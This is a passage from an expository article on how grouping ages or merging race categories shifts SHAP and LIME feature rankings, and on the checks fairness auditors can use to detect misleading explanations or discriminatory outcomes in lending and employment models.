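Age's own rank was less stable. With three equi-width buckets, it moved by at least one place for 80% of people under SHAP and 62% under LIME. The median shift under SHAP was 1.5 places. With each of the other five groupings, the median shift was zero for both methods.

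Changing LIME's seed altered its ranking more than grouping ages did. Two ungrouped runs with different seeds had a median correlation of 0.944, compared with 0.997 for SHAP. The grouped and ungrouped runs shared a seed, so this doesn't mean that grouping makes LIME more stable.

### Why SHAP moved more than LIME

Age's share of the explanation's total changed 3.0 to 14.1 times as much under SHAP as under LIME, while LIME's results varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's between repeated runs. With Patel's retrained forest, age's share again changed more under SHAP, by a median of 2.0 percentage points compared with 0.7 under LIME.

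Patel offers three possible reasons for the gap and doesn't choose between them. One is that SHAP values have to add up to the prediction minus the average. If grouping raises the predictions for a person and everyone similar by 0.05 but doesn't change the average, SHAP has to divide the extra 0.05 among the features. LIME can add it to the intercept of its linear model and leave the slope for age unchanged. Consistent with this, people whose predictions changed more tended to have larger changes in age's SHAP value, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.76, but the correlations for LIME were only about 0.10.

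Another possible reason is that LIME smooths over the buckets. Grouping turns a model's gradual response to age into a staircase, and a line fitted across several steps can have almost the same slope as before. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, studied a simplified version of LIME without binning. They prove that, with enough samples, a feature's coefficient is

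$$\frac{\operatorname{cov}\bigl(a_i,\, f(a)\bigr)}{\sigma^2}$$

where $a$ is a randomly altered version of the person, $a_i$ is its value for that feature, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the alterations.

A similar calculation shows how much smoothing could matter. Suppose predictions rise in a straight line with age, and the population's ages and LIME's altered ages are both spread evenly over $k$ equal-width buckets. Replacing ages with midpoints lowers LIME's slope by a fraction $1/k^2$, which is 11% for three buckets and 1% for ten. Age's SHAP values change by an average of $1/k$ of their typical size, or 33% for three buckets and 10% for ten. SHAP's relative change is therefore three times LIME's with three buckets and ten times with ten. A forest's predictions don't follow a straight line, but these ratios are similar to the gaps Patel measured.

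LIME's default settings make smoothing more likely. According to LIME's documentation, it draws altered values around the average of the training data rather than around the person. Its default weighting is also very broad with 12 features. Under Ribeiro and colleagues' formula, a version of the person altered only in age, by two standard deviations, keeps 55% of full weight. If Patel kept these defaults, LIME fitted its line across much of the adult age range.

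Because the runs shared a seed, LIME's response to grouping was probably small. The remaining alternative is that LIME's random variation hides a real effect of similar size. That would explain why its changes look small compared with its noise floor, but not why the changes themselves are so small. With ten equi-width buckets, LIME's typical change was 6% of its noise floor. If noise had swamped the comparison, the change would have been about as large as the floor.

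Patel proposes testing these explanations by narrowing the range over which LIME fits its line. If smoothing is responsible, the effect of grouping should appear once that range is narrower than a bucket. In simulated data, Zhang and colleagues found that LIME often missed features that mattered only near a particular point. Drawing the altered values ten times closer to one such point let LIME find the features that mattered there.

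LIME's smaller response doesn't make it safer for an audit. The forest received different ages, so an explanation that stayed the same could have failed to reflect the difference. An auditor would also need to know how much LIME's coefficient for age varies between runs before relying on a single run.

### The limits of one experiment

Patel tested one feature in one dataset with one type of model, and the same buckets could affect other models differently. For instance, a model whose predictions jump at age 40 would be very sensitive to whether a bucket moves people across that age, while a model with no jumps might barely be affected.

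With five equi-width buckets, using each bucket's median age instead of its midpoint raised the typical change in age's share from 0.9 to 1.2 percentage points under SHAP but lowered it from 0.26 to 0.05 points under LIME. Race categories have no midpoints or medians, so the experiment can't show how far merging them would move race's SHAP value beyond the noise floor.

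## Why the studies differ on ranks, and what else moves them

Hwang and colleagues found that grouping ages could move age by as much as 20 places in a person's SHAP ranking, while Patel found that rankings barely moved. Both findings can be right, because the 20-place shifts are the largest changes in a long list of features and Patel's result is the typical change in a short list.

| | Shifts of up to 20 places | Rankings that barely move |
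|---|---|---|
| Data | Virginia, 2018 | US census, 1994 |
| Model | XGBoost, retrained for each grouping | Random forest, fixed |
| Entries in the ranking | At least 21 | 12 |
| Age buckets | 5 or 10 | 3, 5 or 10 |
| Headline figure | Largest shifts | Median of 120 people |

The number of buckets can't explain the difference. Patel's largest changes came with three buckets, and with five or ten the median shift in age's rank was zero. The data and models may explain some of it. About 44% of the people in the Virginia data earn more than $50,000, compared with 24% in the 1994 data, so the $50,000 cutoff falls at a different point in each income distribution. Retraining alone can also change ranks. But the length of the ranked list and the choice to report extremes or medians are enough to produce both studies' main findings.

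### Counting features or columns

A feature can move at most seven places in a list of eight, and a 20-place shift needs at least 21 entries. The ranking with the 20-place shifts must therefore count one-hot columns separately, although this is an inference because the paper doesn't describe how the researchers built the list.

Ranking columns instead of whole features makes large shifts in rank easier, because many columns have SHAP values close to zero. Each person has only one occupation, so all the other occupation columns contain a 0, as they do for most of the background data. Suppose 30 such columns have absolute SHAP values spread evenly between 0.001 and 0.003. If age's value falls from 0.003 to 0.0015, age drops more than 20 places, although it already had almost no influence. In a list of whole features, the same change might not move age at all.

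### What a high rank correlation can hide

Patel compared whole rankings using Spearman's correlation:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of features and $d_i$ is the number of places that feature $i$ moved. Suppose age falls $m$ places and the other features keep their order. Age adds $m^2$ to the sum. Each of the $m$ features that overtake it moves up one place and adds 1. The correlation is then

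$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6(m^2+m)}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The table shows the result for a list of eight features, for Patel's 12 features, and for the 106 columns Patel's model uses internally.

| Places age falls | 8 features | 12 features | 106 columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.976 | 0.993 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.929 | 0.979 | 1.000 |
| 4 | 0.762 | 0.930 | 1.000 |
| 7 | 0.333 | 0.804 | 1.000 |
| 20 | – | – | 0.998 |

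Patel's lowest median correlation for SHAP was 0.979, the value that would result if one feature moved two places or if three separate pairs of neighbors swapped. If age fell from first to fifth, the correlation would still be 0.930, which looks like close agreement. In a list of 106 columns, it would be 0.998 even if one column fell 20 places. That is higher than Patel's median under four of the six groupings, so the same pair of rankings could support both studies' main findings.

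Spearman's correlation also gives equal weight to the top and bottom of a list. Among 12 features, the correlation is 0.930 whether one feature falls from first to fifth or from eighth to twelfth. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, by Hwang and colleagues, uses *rank-biased overlap*, which gives more weight to the top. With that paper's settings, the distance between the rankings before and after is 0.16 for the fall from first to fifth and 0.02 for the fall from eighth to twelfth.

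Patel's null result is still informative because the typical person kept the same first feature, top three and top five under every grouping, so a short list of reasons would have contained the same features before and after. Patel also warns that a rank correlation can hide changes in the SHAP values themselves, which matter to anyone comparing how much age and occupation contributed.

However, an audit is often about people who aren't typical. Nearly half of the 120 could have had a different top three without lowering the median. Patel doesn't report separate results for people whose age ranked first, the group in which Hwang and colleagues found frequent drops of three to five places. In their fixed-model tests, Hwang and colleagues also ran a 300-trial search for the boundaries that would push age furthest down. Patel used only standard buckets, so the null result doesn't show how much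 a company could change the ranks by choosing its buckets deliberately.

### Rerunning SHAP on the same model

Ranks can change even without any grouping. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, published in January 2026, Hwang and colleagues explained each person's prediction five times, keeping the model fixed but drawing 100 new background rows each time. They then compared all ten pairs of runs. For this test, they kept the encoding inside the model, so each feature was ranked as a whole.

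To decide whether a change in the top three was large, the researchers compared it with a baseline from a *Mallows model*, which generates random variations on a shared ranking. The baseline is low enough that replacing even one of the three features exceeds it, so the percentages below show how often two runs had different features in their top three. They are for FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data, which had the highest percentages of the five model types.

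| Dataset | Features | Top three differ | First feature differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACS Income | 8 | 24% | – |
| German Credit | 16 | 28% | 4.4% |
| Diabetes | 8 | 30% | 5.9% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | 49% | 42.9% |

For this neural network, the top three features changed in about one in four comparisons on ACS Income, even without any grouping. An analyst who drew new background rows after grouping the ages could easily attribute such a change to the grouping.

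Give Me Some Credit is a dataset for predicting whether borrowers will fall seriously behind on their payments. For 67.7% of the people in it, the top-ranked feature was not the same in all five runs. With several types of model, rankings on this dataset varied at least as much for confident predictions as for uncertain ones.

The SHAP values changed much less than you would expect from the ranks. With 100 background rows, the overall distance between two explanations almost never exceeded its random baseline. Patel found that the values changed clearly and the ranks hardly did, but the two papers judge change by very different standards, so their findings may not conflict. Patel compared changes in age's SHAP value with a noise floor of 0.00036, while Hwang and colleagues' formula puts the lowest baseline for eight features at about 0.12. Patel's largest typical change, 0.0215, is 59 times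 that noise floor but less than a fifth of Hwang and colleagues' baseline.

### Correlated features and retrained models

Training a model again with a new seed can also reorder its features, particularly if they are correlated. *The Attribution Impossibility*, published in May 2026, proves a limit on how well any ranking can cope with this. The theorem is about global rankings, such as those based on mean absolute SHAP values, and it involves three properties:

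- A ranking is *faithful* to a model if it places one feature above another whenever the model gives the first more importance.
- It is *stable* if it is the same for every model.
- It is *complete* if it puts every pair of features in order.

The theorem assumes that for any two features in a correlated group, some model relies more on the first and another relies more on the second. Under that assumption, no ranking can have all three properties. Suppose one credit model relies more on income and another relies more on the ratio of debt to income. A complete ranking has to put one of these features first, say income. A stable ranking puts income first for both models, so it is wrong about the second model.

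The proof is correct, and the researchers checked it by computer in the proof language Lean, but the result follows almost entirely from the assumption. Under the paper's definition of faithfulness, completeness isn't needed, because a ranking faithful to both credit models would have to put income above the debt ratio and the debt ratio above income. The conflict involves all three properties only if a faithful ranking may tie two features but never reverse a model's order. The same proof works for that version.

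The paper argues that correlated features will inevitably change places in the ranking, with each order occurring half the time. This argument requires the two features to be interchangeable, so that swapping them changes neither the distribution of the data nor how the training procedure treats them. It also requires exact ties to have zero probability, and the paper describes its own support for that step as informal.

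Age is rarely interchangeable with another feature. In the paper's data from the lender Lending Club, age had a correlation of 0.86 with the length of a person's credit history. But age contributed about three times as much to the models' predictions, and their order was stable. Correlated features can swap ranks, but only if they also have similar importance.

The paper's finding that 68% of datasets were unstable needs similar care. The researchers trained 20 XGBoost models on each of 77 datasets and counted a dataset as unstable if at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 changed order in more than 10% of the models. Because one pair is enough, datasets with many features qualify more easily. The rate was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest. The 35% rate is a better guide to census data with 8 or 12 features. In another of the paper's tests,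 10 of the 91 feature pairs in the Adult income data were unstable.

A single unstable pair can still affect many people. In a simulation with five correlated types of income, the researchers trained 25 models and looked at 6,602 rejected loan applicants. For 43.2% of them, the main reason for rejection depended on which model supplied it. Salary and bonus changed places most often.

Whether retraining or rerunning matters more depends on the data. On breast cancer data, 87% of feature pairs were unstable across 20 retrained neural networks, but only 11% were unstable with a single network and 50 redrawn background rows. On the much larger ACS Income dataset, rerunning generally mattered more.

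### Close values make fragile ranks

Rerunning SHAP, retraining a model and grouping ages all most easily change the ranks of features with similar SHAP values. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* includes an extreme example from the German Credit data, an applicant whose predicted probability of being a bad credit risk is 94%. The table shows how six features varied over five SHAP runs on the same model.

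| Feature | Median SHAP value | Range | Ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.055 | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1 to 4 |
| Checking account | 0.050 | 0.025 to 0.065 | 1 to 5 |
| Credit amount | 0.042 | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1 to 6 |
| Credit history | 0.038 | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3 to 11 |
| Loan duration | 0.020 | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2 to 5 |
| Existing credits | 0.004 | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2 to 11 |

The medians of the first four features are within 0.017 of each other, while every feature's value varied by at least 0.037. No feature ranked in the top three in more than three of the five runs, whereas the median person in the dataset had three features that ranked in the top three in at least four runs.

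*The Attribution Impossibility* gives a formula for this fragility in retrained models. Suppose one feature's lead over another averages $\Delta$ and varies between models with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. If the variation is roughly normal, the chance that a single model reverses their usual order is

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The chance is 2% if the average lead is two standard deviations, 31% if it is half a standard deviation, and 50% if there is no lead at all. The same reasoning applies to reruns of SHAP on one model.

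*Assessing Explanation Fragility of SHAP using Counterfactuals* (Käsbohrer, Mair and Jiang, 2026) reports that small, realistic changes to an input can cause large shifts in the importance SHAP gives to its features. Slight changes in a person's data can also alter one feature's lead over the others.

### Random and systematic changes

Averaging several runs can reduce random variation, but it doesn't remove a *systematic* change, which affects a person's SHAP values the same way every time.

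| Cause of the change | Type | What averaging many runs gives |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP's sample of feature groups | Random | The exact values for that background |
| Randomly drawn background rows | Random | The values for the full background data |
| Training seed | Random | The average of many models |
| Bucketization | Systematic | The values for the grouped data |
| A summarized background | Systematic | The values for the summary |

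Averaging $M$ independent runs divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt{M}$. If a feature's lead is half a standard deviation, a single run reverses the order 31% of the time, but an average of 25 runs does so less than 1% of the time. Using more background rows has a similar effect. On Give Me Some Credit, raising the number of rows from 100 to 1,600 cut the share of comparisons with different top threes from 49% to 19%. On the small diabetes dataset, using all 313 training rows cut that share to about zero.

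Averaging over training seeds also stabilizes the ranking. On German Credit, two features, the applicant's job and whether they had a telephone, changed order in 40% of retrained models. Averaging the SHAP values of 25 models removed the reversals, but the resulting ranking describes all 25 together, and an applicant rejected by one of them may need to know how that model worked.

Bucketization changes the lead itself. If it shifts age's lead over the next feature by $b$, the chance that an average of $M$ runs puts age behind becomes

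$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{(\Delta + b)\sqrt{M}}{\sigma}\right)$$

Suppose age leads another feature by 0.01, the standard deviation is also 0.01, and grouping lowers the lead by 0.02. The table shows how often age would rank below the other feature.

| | One run | Average of 25 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ungrouped ages | 16% | Almost never |
| Grouped ages | 84% | Almost always |

With a single run, an analyst could get either order from either version of the data. Averaging over runs makes age's lower rank on the grouped data nearly certain. Patel's results were also consistent across three seeds. With three equi-width buckets, the median change in age's share of the explanation was 5.17, 5.16 and 5.16 percentage points.

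If each XGBoost tree uses every row and column, the seed has no effect, and *The Attribution Impossibility* reports identical rankings from 50 seeds. Grouping the ages could still change that ranking, and testing more seeds would not show it.

Consistent results can be misleading. Some analysts replace randomly drawn background rows with a summary made by *K-means*, an algorithm that finds representative points in the data. Hwang and colleagues found that this made reruns much more consistent. But for a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the K-means summary produced a different top three features from the full background in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% for randomly drawn rows.

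Switching from SHAP to another explanation method is also a systematic change. Laberge and Ahmad (2026), in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping*, prove that such methods disagree because of interactions between groups of features, and they reduce the disagreement by choosing groups to suit the data. Their technique combines whole features, such as age and occupation, without changing anyone's recorded age, whereas bucketization replaces that age. An explanation of bucketized data can therefore describe someone of a different age, even if it is perfectly repeatable.

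## What a low rank for age or race can show, and how to check it

A low SHAP rank for age can seem to clear a model of age discrimination. That conclusion needs three premises:

- The grouped feature stands for the attribute, so a finding about "under 50" and "50 and over" is a finding about age.
- A feature's SHAP rank measures how much the model relies on it.
- A model that relies little on an attribute does not discriminate by it.

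Any of them can fail while the other two hold.

### What broad groups hide

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by age, but an auditor still has to decide which ages to compare. Regoli, Castelnovo and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Enough?*, ask whether each year of age should be its own group or whether a few broad classes are enough. They point out that people under 30 and people over 60 may fare equally well overall, while those aged 20 to 25 fare very differently from those aged 60 to 65.

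Suppose a lender approves 45% of applicants aged 20 to 25, 75% of those aged 26 to 29, 75% of those aged 60 to 65, and 45% of those over 65. If the four groups are the same size, combining them into two buckets, 20 to 29 and 60 or older, gives each bucket a 60% approval rate. This hides the 30-point gap between applicants aged 20 to 25 and those aged 60 to 65. Positive and negative SHAP values can cancel within a bucket in the same way.

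Merging race categories can hide differences just as large. *Auditing Discriminatory Patterns in Mortgage Lending Through Association Rules and Fair Binning* (Rathod, Chande and Nagda, 2026) reports denial rates for seven race categories among 103,481 mortgage applications in the Chicago area. Its counts are detailed enough to calculate approval rates under different mergers. The last column divides the lower approval rate by the higher one. Under the four-fifths rule, a US guideline from employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign.

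| Comparison | Denial rates | Ratio of approval rates |
|---|---|---|
| Black and White | 38.6% and 20.9% | 0.78 |
| All other categories together and White | 31.2% and 20.9% | 0.87 |
| White with Black, and all other categories together | 24.1% and 22.4% | 0.98 |

The ratio for Black applicants is below the threshold when they have their own category. Merging them with Asian applicants, whose denial rate is 21.6%, and with four smaller categories raises the ratio above the threshold. Merging them with White applicants almost eliminates the difference. This comparison uses no model or explanation, so the effect comes entirely from the categories.

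Grouping other features can also affect how a model treats women or Black applicants. Asudeh, Asoodeh and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Binning for Fairness-aware Attribute Representation*, measure the bias of a set of buckets by how far a group's share of any bucket $B_j$ strays from its share of the whole dataset:

$$\beta = \max_{l,\,j}\left|\frac{|G_l \cap B_j|}{|B_j|} - \frac{|G_l|}{n}\right|$$

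Here $G_l$ is the set of people in group $l$, and $n$ is the total number of people. If half the applicants are women but women make up three-quarters of the youngest bucket, the bias is at least 0.25. A model can then use the bucket as a clue to sex.

The researchers divided age, loan amount and loan duration in the German Credit data into six equal-sized buckets each. The bias for age was 0.25. They then moved the bucket boundaries to reduce the bias and retrained a logistic regression after each change.

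| | Original buckets | Bias cut to 60% | Bias cut to about 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's favorable rate minus men's | −5.5 points | −1.5 points | −0.5 points |
| Accuracy | 67% | 70% | 70% |
| F1 score | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.18 |

The last column is weaker evidence than the middle one. About 70% of the people in this dataset are good risks, so a model could reach 70% accuracy by approving everyone, and it would then treat men and women identically. The last column's low F1 score, which combines the share of bad risks the model finds with the share of its bad-risk predictions that are correct, suggests that the model was moving toward approving everyone. In the middle column, the gap shrank without a fall in F1.

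Rathod and colleagues applied the same method to incomes in the mortgage data and found less benefit. With five equal-sized buckets, the racial bias was 9.6%. The method could reduce it only to 8%, and bucket sizes then deviated from equal by an average of 29%. The patterns that best predicted denial stayed the same, because they depended on applicants' debts relative to income, which the researchers had not regrouped. Moving bucket boundaries can therefore change a measured disparity, but how much depends on whether the decisions use the regrouped feature.

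### Two readings of a lower rank

Hwang and colleagues treat the drop in age's rank as a misleading account of the model, because the company has kept its decision rule while making age look less important. The other interpretation is that SHAP has correctly described how the model responds to a coarser input. Patel doesn't choose between them, arguing that the right interpretation depends on what the user believes the explanation is about.

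When the model in use receives exact ages, it scores Ann, the 25-year-old in the earlier example, −1.6 and a 45-year-old with the same education, hours and occupation −0.8. After grouping, both enter the explainer as 35-year-olds and receive identical explanations, in which age has a SHAP value of −0.4. Nobody could learn from these explanations that the model scores Ann 0.8 lower than the 45-year-old because of her age.

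On the first reading, Ann's explanation is wrong about her rejection. On the second, it is a correct explanation for a 35-year-old, and the mistake is giving it to Ann. The readings differ on whether SHAP or the person who prepared the data is at fault, but on either one, the lower rank is not good evidence about how the model treated her.

If the lender instead groups ages before every real decision, the grouped explanation is the right one to audit. The model never receives Ann's exact age of 25, so an explanation based on it would describe a distinction that the lender does not make.

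Even with the right inputs, a low rank does not mean that the attribute made no difference to the decision. Suppose an additive model has an average score of zero and rejects anyone below zero. An applicant called Dana has these SHAP values:

| Education | Hours worked | Occupation | Age | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.9 | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.1 |

Age ranks last, but without its contribution Dana would have scored +0.1 and the lender would have approved her. The larger values nearly cancel, so the smallest one is enough to change the outcome.

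*The Attribution Impossibility* raises a further objection with an example of an audit for proxy discrimination, in which retraining with another seed could move zip code from third place to eighth. The paper concludes that the audit result depends on the seed and "not on the model's actual reliance on the protected attribute". That conclusion goes too far, because the two training runs produce two models, which may rely on zip code to different degrees. The paper proposes averaging over many trained models, which is therefore better suited to judging a training procedure than to auditing the one model in use.

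### Unequal outcomes from a model that ignores race

Race can have a SHAP value of exactly zero in a model that still produces very different outcomes for Black and White applicants. Suppose a lender has 100 Black and 100 White applicants. Its model receives race as an input but uses only homeownership, predicting a 0.8 chance of repayment for homeowners and 0.3 for everyone else. The lender approves anyone whose predicted chance is above 0.5.

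| | Own a home | Approved | SHAP value of race |
|---|---|---|---|
| White applicants | 70 | 70% | 0 |
| Black applicants | 40 | 40% | 0 |

Race gets a SHAP value of zero because swapping an applicant's race with that of a background row never changes the prediction. The average prediction is 0.575, so homeownership gets +0.225 for owners and −0.275 for everyone else. The ratio of approval rates is 0.57, far below the four-fifths threshold. Grouping does not cause this result, and an exact explanation would give the same one.

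These are marginal SHAP values. Conditional values would give race +0.0375 for White applicants and −0.0375 for Black applicants, because race is associated with homeownership. Race would still rank below homeownership for every applicant.

Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, gives a similar counterexample and shows that it requires correlation between the features. If race were independent of every other feature, and its SHAP value were zero for everyone, predictions would be independent of race too. Because other features can be correlated with race, removing race from the model doesn't solve the problem, as Mougan Navarro (2025) also points out in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a review, uses the term "correlation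 laundering" for cases where neutral-looking features receive the importance that would otherwise go to the protected attribute.

The mortgage data provide a similar real example, though with a different method. Rathod and colleagues searched the applications for common combinations of characteristics that predicted denial. The three rules they found all involved high debt relative to income, and none included race. One reason is that a rule had to cover at least 10% of all applications, and denied Black applicants made up only about 6%. The researchers then sorted applicants into five clusters by income, loan size, debt and loan-to-value ratio. In one cluster, lenders denied 44.8% of Black applicants and 20.3% of White applicants. Differences in credit scores, which the data lack, may explain part of the gap, but the absence of race from the rules was not evidence of equal treatment.

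### Why a high rank does not prove unlawful treatment

The opposite inference has problems too. In February 2026, Raymond Sheh, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, explained SHAP to a book club of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the organization of US state insurance regulators. His slides, *Shapley Values and the Reason for Explanation* (2026), give his personal views, not regulatory policy. In one example, being 25 adds 0.279 to the output of a model that openly uses the driver's age. The number shows that age affected this prediction, but not whether an insurer may use age in that way.

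Whether a SHAP rank raises a legal question depends on where the model is used. Among the EU anti-discrimination directives that Regoli and colleagues list, the one covering age applies only to employment, while the one covering race also applies to goods and services. The same SHAP rank for age could therefore raise a legal question about a hiring model but not, under those directives, about a car insurance model. A court may also accept an objective justification for some differences in treatment. In addition, an attribute can rank high because it raised a person's score.

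One of Sheh's suggestions for understanding a model's behavior across a population is to consider only very high SHAP values. This would filter out some unreliable numbers, but an auditor who did this would overlook Dana.

### Checks on the explanation

No single check covers all these failures, and researchers have tested some much more thoroughly than others.

| Check | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
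| Explain the inputs the model receives in use | One prediction per person to compare scores | Follows from Patel's proof, but untested as a safeguard |
| Record the grouping | Almost none | Only recommended |
| Compare several groupings | About 2.5 seconds per KernelSHAP explanation in Patel's setup | Effects measured, but not how well the check exposes manipulation |
| Compare changes with the noise floor | At least one extra run | Tested |
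| Report fidelity for each group | Two predictions per person | Tested on surrogates, but not on regrouped data |
| Treat one-hot columns as one feature | Less computation than separate columns | Tested |
| Change only the attribute | One prediction per alternative value | Tested |
| Compare groups' outcomes | Reliable records of the attribute | Tested |

If a company groups ages only for the auditor, the auditor can address this directly by explaining the inputs that the model receives in use. The auditor would need a sample of the inputs and scores from real decisions, as well as the data that the company processed for the audit. For example, Ann's logged score is −1.6, but the average prediction plus her grouped SHAP values is −1.2. The mismatch would show that the explainer had received different inputs than the model had, even though the decision was the same.

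This comparison can't help if the company falsifies its logs or if the grouping doesn't change the score. The auditor must also confirm that the model supplied is the one in use. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* notes that SHAP and LIME rely only on a model's outputs, so they cannot detect a substitute.

Patel recommends recording how the data were processed with every explanation, and Hwang and colleagues want audit rules to cover these processing choices. A useful record would list the bucket boundaries, the representative values, the treatment of merged race categories and the background data. Another auditor could then reproduce the result, but could not tell from the record alone whether a different grouping would have changed it.

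The auditor can find that out by calculating age's rank under several ordinary groupings, ideally chosen before seeing any results. Suppose age ranks between second and fourth with five-year bands, ten-year bands and equal-sized buckets, but seventh with the company's buckets. The company would then have to explain its choice. The comparison could expose a deliberate search for boundaries like the one Hwang and colleagues ran. But they propose no technical defense, and nobody has measured how often such a comparison would catch a manipulated explanation.

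An auditor who has only the company's buckets can't split them but can merge them. If age's rank falls sharply each time the auditor merges neighboring buckets, exact ages might well have ranked higher than the company's buckets did.

The computing time depends mainly on the number of people. Repeating Patel's main comparison for 120 people takes 2,520 KernelSHAP explanations, or about an hour and three-quarters at the same speed. Explaining all 46,144 people in the Virginia income data once would take about 32 hours. Patel's whole study, including the LIME runs, took 62 minutes on 12 processor cores. Auditors of tree-based models can save time by using TreeSHAP.

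Comparing the changes with the noise floor keeps an auditor from mistaking random variation for an effect of the buckets, provided the reruns draw new background rows whenever the audit does. The comparison can't show whether the explanation describes the right input.

Reporting fidelity separately for each race or age group shows which groups receive explanations that contradict the decisions made about them. This would catch Ben's explanation but miss Ann's, because hers still adds up to a rejection. Treating one-hot columns as one feature avoids the errors of ranking the columns separately or adding up their importances, but it can't restore distinctions lost by merging categories.

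### Checks on the decisions

An auditor can also test the model without SHAP by changing only the protected attribute. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) treats a decision rule as biased if it reaches different decisions about two people who differ only in that attribute. If the auditor changes Ben's age from 25 to 45, his score rises from −0.2 to +0.6 and the rejection becomes an approval. Changing Ann's age raises her score from −1.6 to −0.8, but she is still rejected, so the auditor should compare scores as well as decisions.

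This test takes little compute. Trying all 77 other ages from 17 to 94 takes 77 predictions per person, while one of Patel's KernelSHAP explanations evaluates the model on 60,000 rows. The auditor needs exact ages and a model that accepts them, and some of the altered records will describe unrealistic people.

The choice of measure also matters. *FairLint-DL* alters age, race, sex and native country together in the 1994 census data, so its results cannot isolate any one of them. Its main score is the entropy of a person's average predicted probability $\bar p$ across the altered versions:

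$$-\bar p \log_2 \bar p - (1-\bar p)\log_2(1-\bar p)$$

The paper's finding that 96% of people exceeded its threshold of 0.1 bits does not support its conclusion that the model changes its prediction for nearly everyone. Someone whose prediction stays at 50% in every version gets the maximum score of 1 bit, even though the attributes have no effect. Anyone whose average probability is between about 1.3% and 98.7% exceeds the threshold.

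The tool's other measure, the ratio of the lowest probability across the versions to the highest, is more informative. It averaged 0.58 on the census data and 0.94 on German Credit. All the German Credit applicants exceeded the entropy threshold, but only 3.5% had a ratio below 0.8. With a trained model, the tool's full analysis took about 12 seconds, including about seven for SHAP and LIME.

Changing only race would reveal nothing wrong with the lender that uses homeownership. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* addresses this by also changing the features that stand in for the attribute. For the lender, that would mean comparing a White homeowner with a Black applicant who doesn't own a home. The test would detect the proxy but exaggerate the difference, since 40% of the Black applicants do own homes.

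Comparing approval rates reveals the 30-point gap without requiring the auditor to identify the proxy. It would miss the lender that approved 60% of both the young and the old, unless the auditor used narrower age ranges. Broad comparisons can also mislead in practice. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) audits a public employment agency in Barcelona, where women made up 51.5% of the people registered and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. Closer comparisons revealed five disparities. For full-time jobs, for example, the ratio of shortlisting rates was only 0.76.

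After finding a gap, an auditor can check which features produce it. *Shapley meets Rawls* (Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard, 2026) measures the difference in outcomes between groups, then uses Shapley's formula to divide that difference among the features. Under most of the five versions of this method, age and hours worked put women at a disadvantage in the 1994 census data, while marital status put men at a disadvantage. For the homeownership lender, this approach would attribute the whole gap to homeownership, but it would not show whether the lender has a good reason to use that feature.

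Equal outcomes can also hide unequal treatment if a model favors a group on one feature and penalizes it on another. Ferrara and Mougan Navarro describe a test for this, in which a second model predicts a person's protected attribute from the SHAP values that explain the first model's output for that person. If the second model does better than chance, the SHAP values differ between groups. For the homeownership lender, it could predict race correctly for 65% of applicants, compared with 50% by chance. Mougan Navarro tested the method on synthetic and census data. Like a comparison of approval rates, the test can flag differences that have a legitimate reason.

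All these comparisons are less reliable for small groups. In one of the mortgage clusters, lenders approved two of 34 Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander applicants, a rate 0.25 times that for White applicants. Two more approvals would have doubled that ratio. *KAISEN* (2026), which tests audits of medical risk models on artificial data, notes that an audit may find no disparity because none exists, because it examined the wrong features, or because the group was too small. Ferrara recommends statistical tests that adapt to a group's size and report when the data are inconclusive.

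Auditors sometimes have no record of applicants' race and guess it from names and addresses. Suppose a fifth of the people labeled Black are White, and a twentieth of those labeled White are Black. With the Chicago denial rates, the measured gap would be 13.3 points instead of 17.7. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) finds that such errors pull estimated disparities toward the majority group even when most labels are right.

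Assigning each person their most likely race is a form of grouping, because it replaces a set of probabilities with one category. Dong, Schein and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction*, studied a commercial file of North Carolina voters labeled this way. The share labeled African-American was 28.2% lower than the share who described themselves that way, and choosing the most likely category accounted for 11.9 points of that shortfall. In a simulation by Kurbucz (2026), in *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities*, a confidence interval based on such labels was 39% narrower than the correct one and contained the true difference only 1% of the time. Dong and colleagues advise auditors to use the probabilities whenever the analysis allows.
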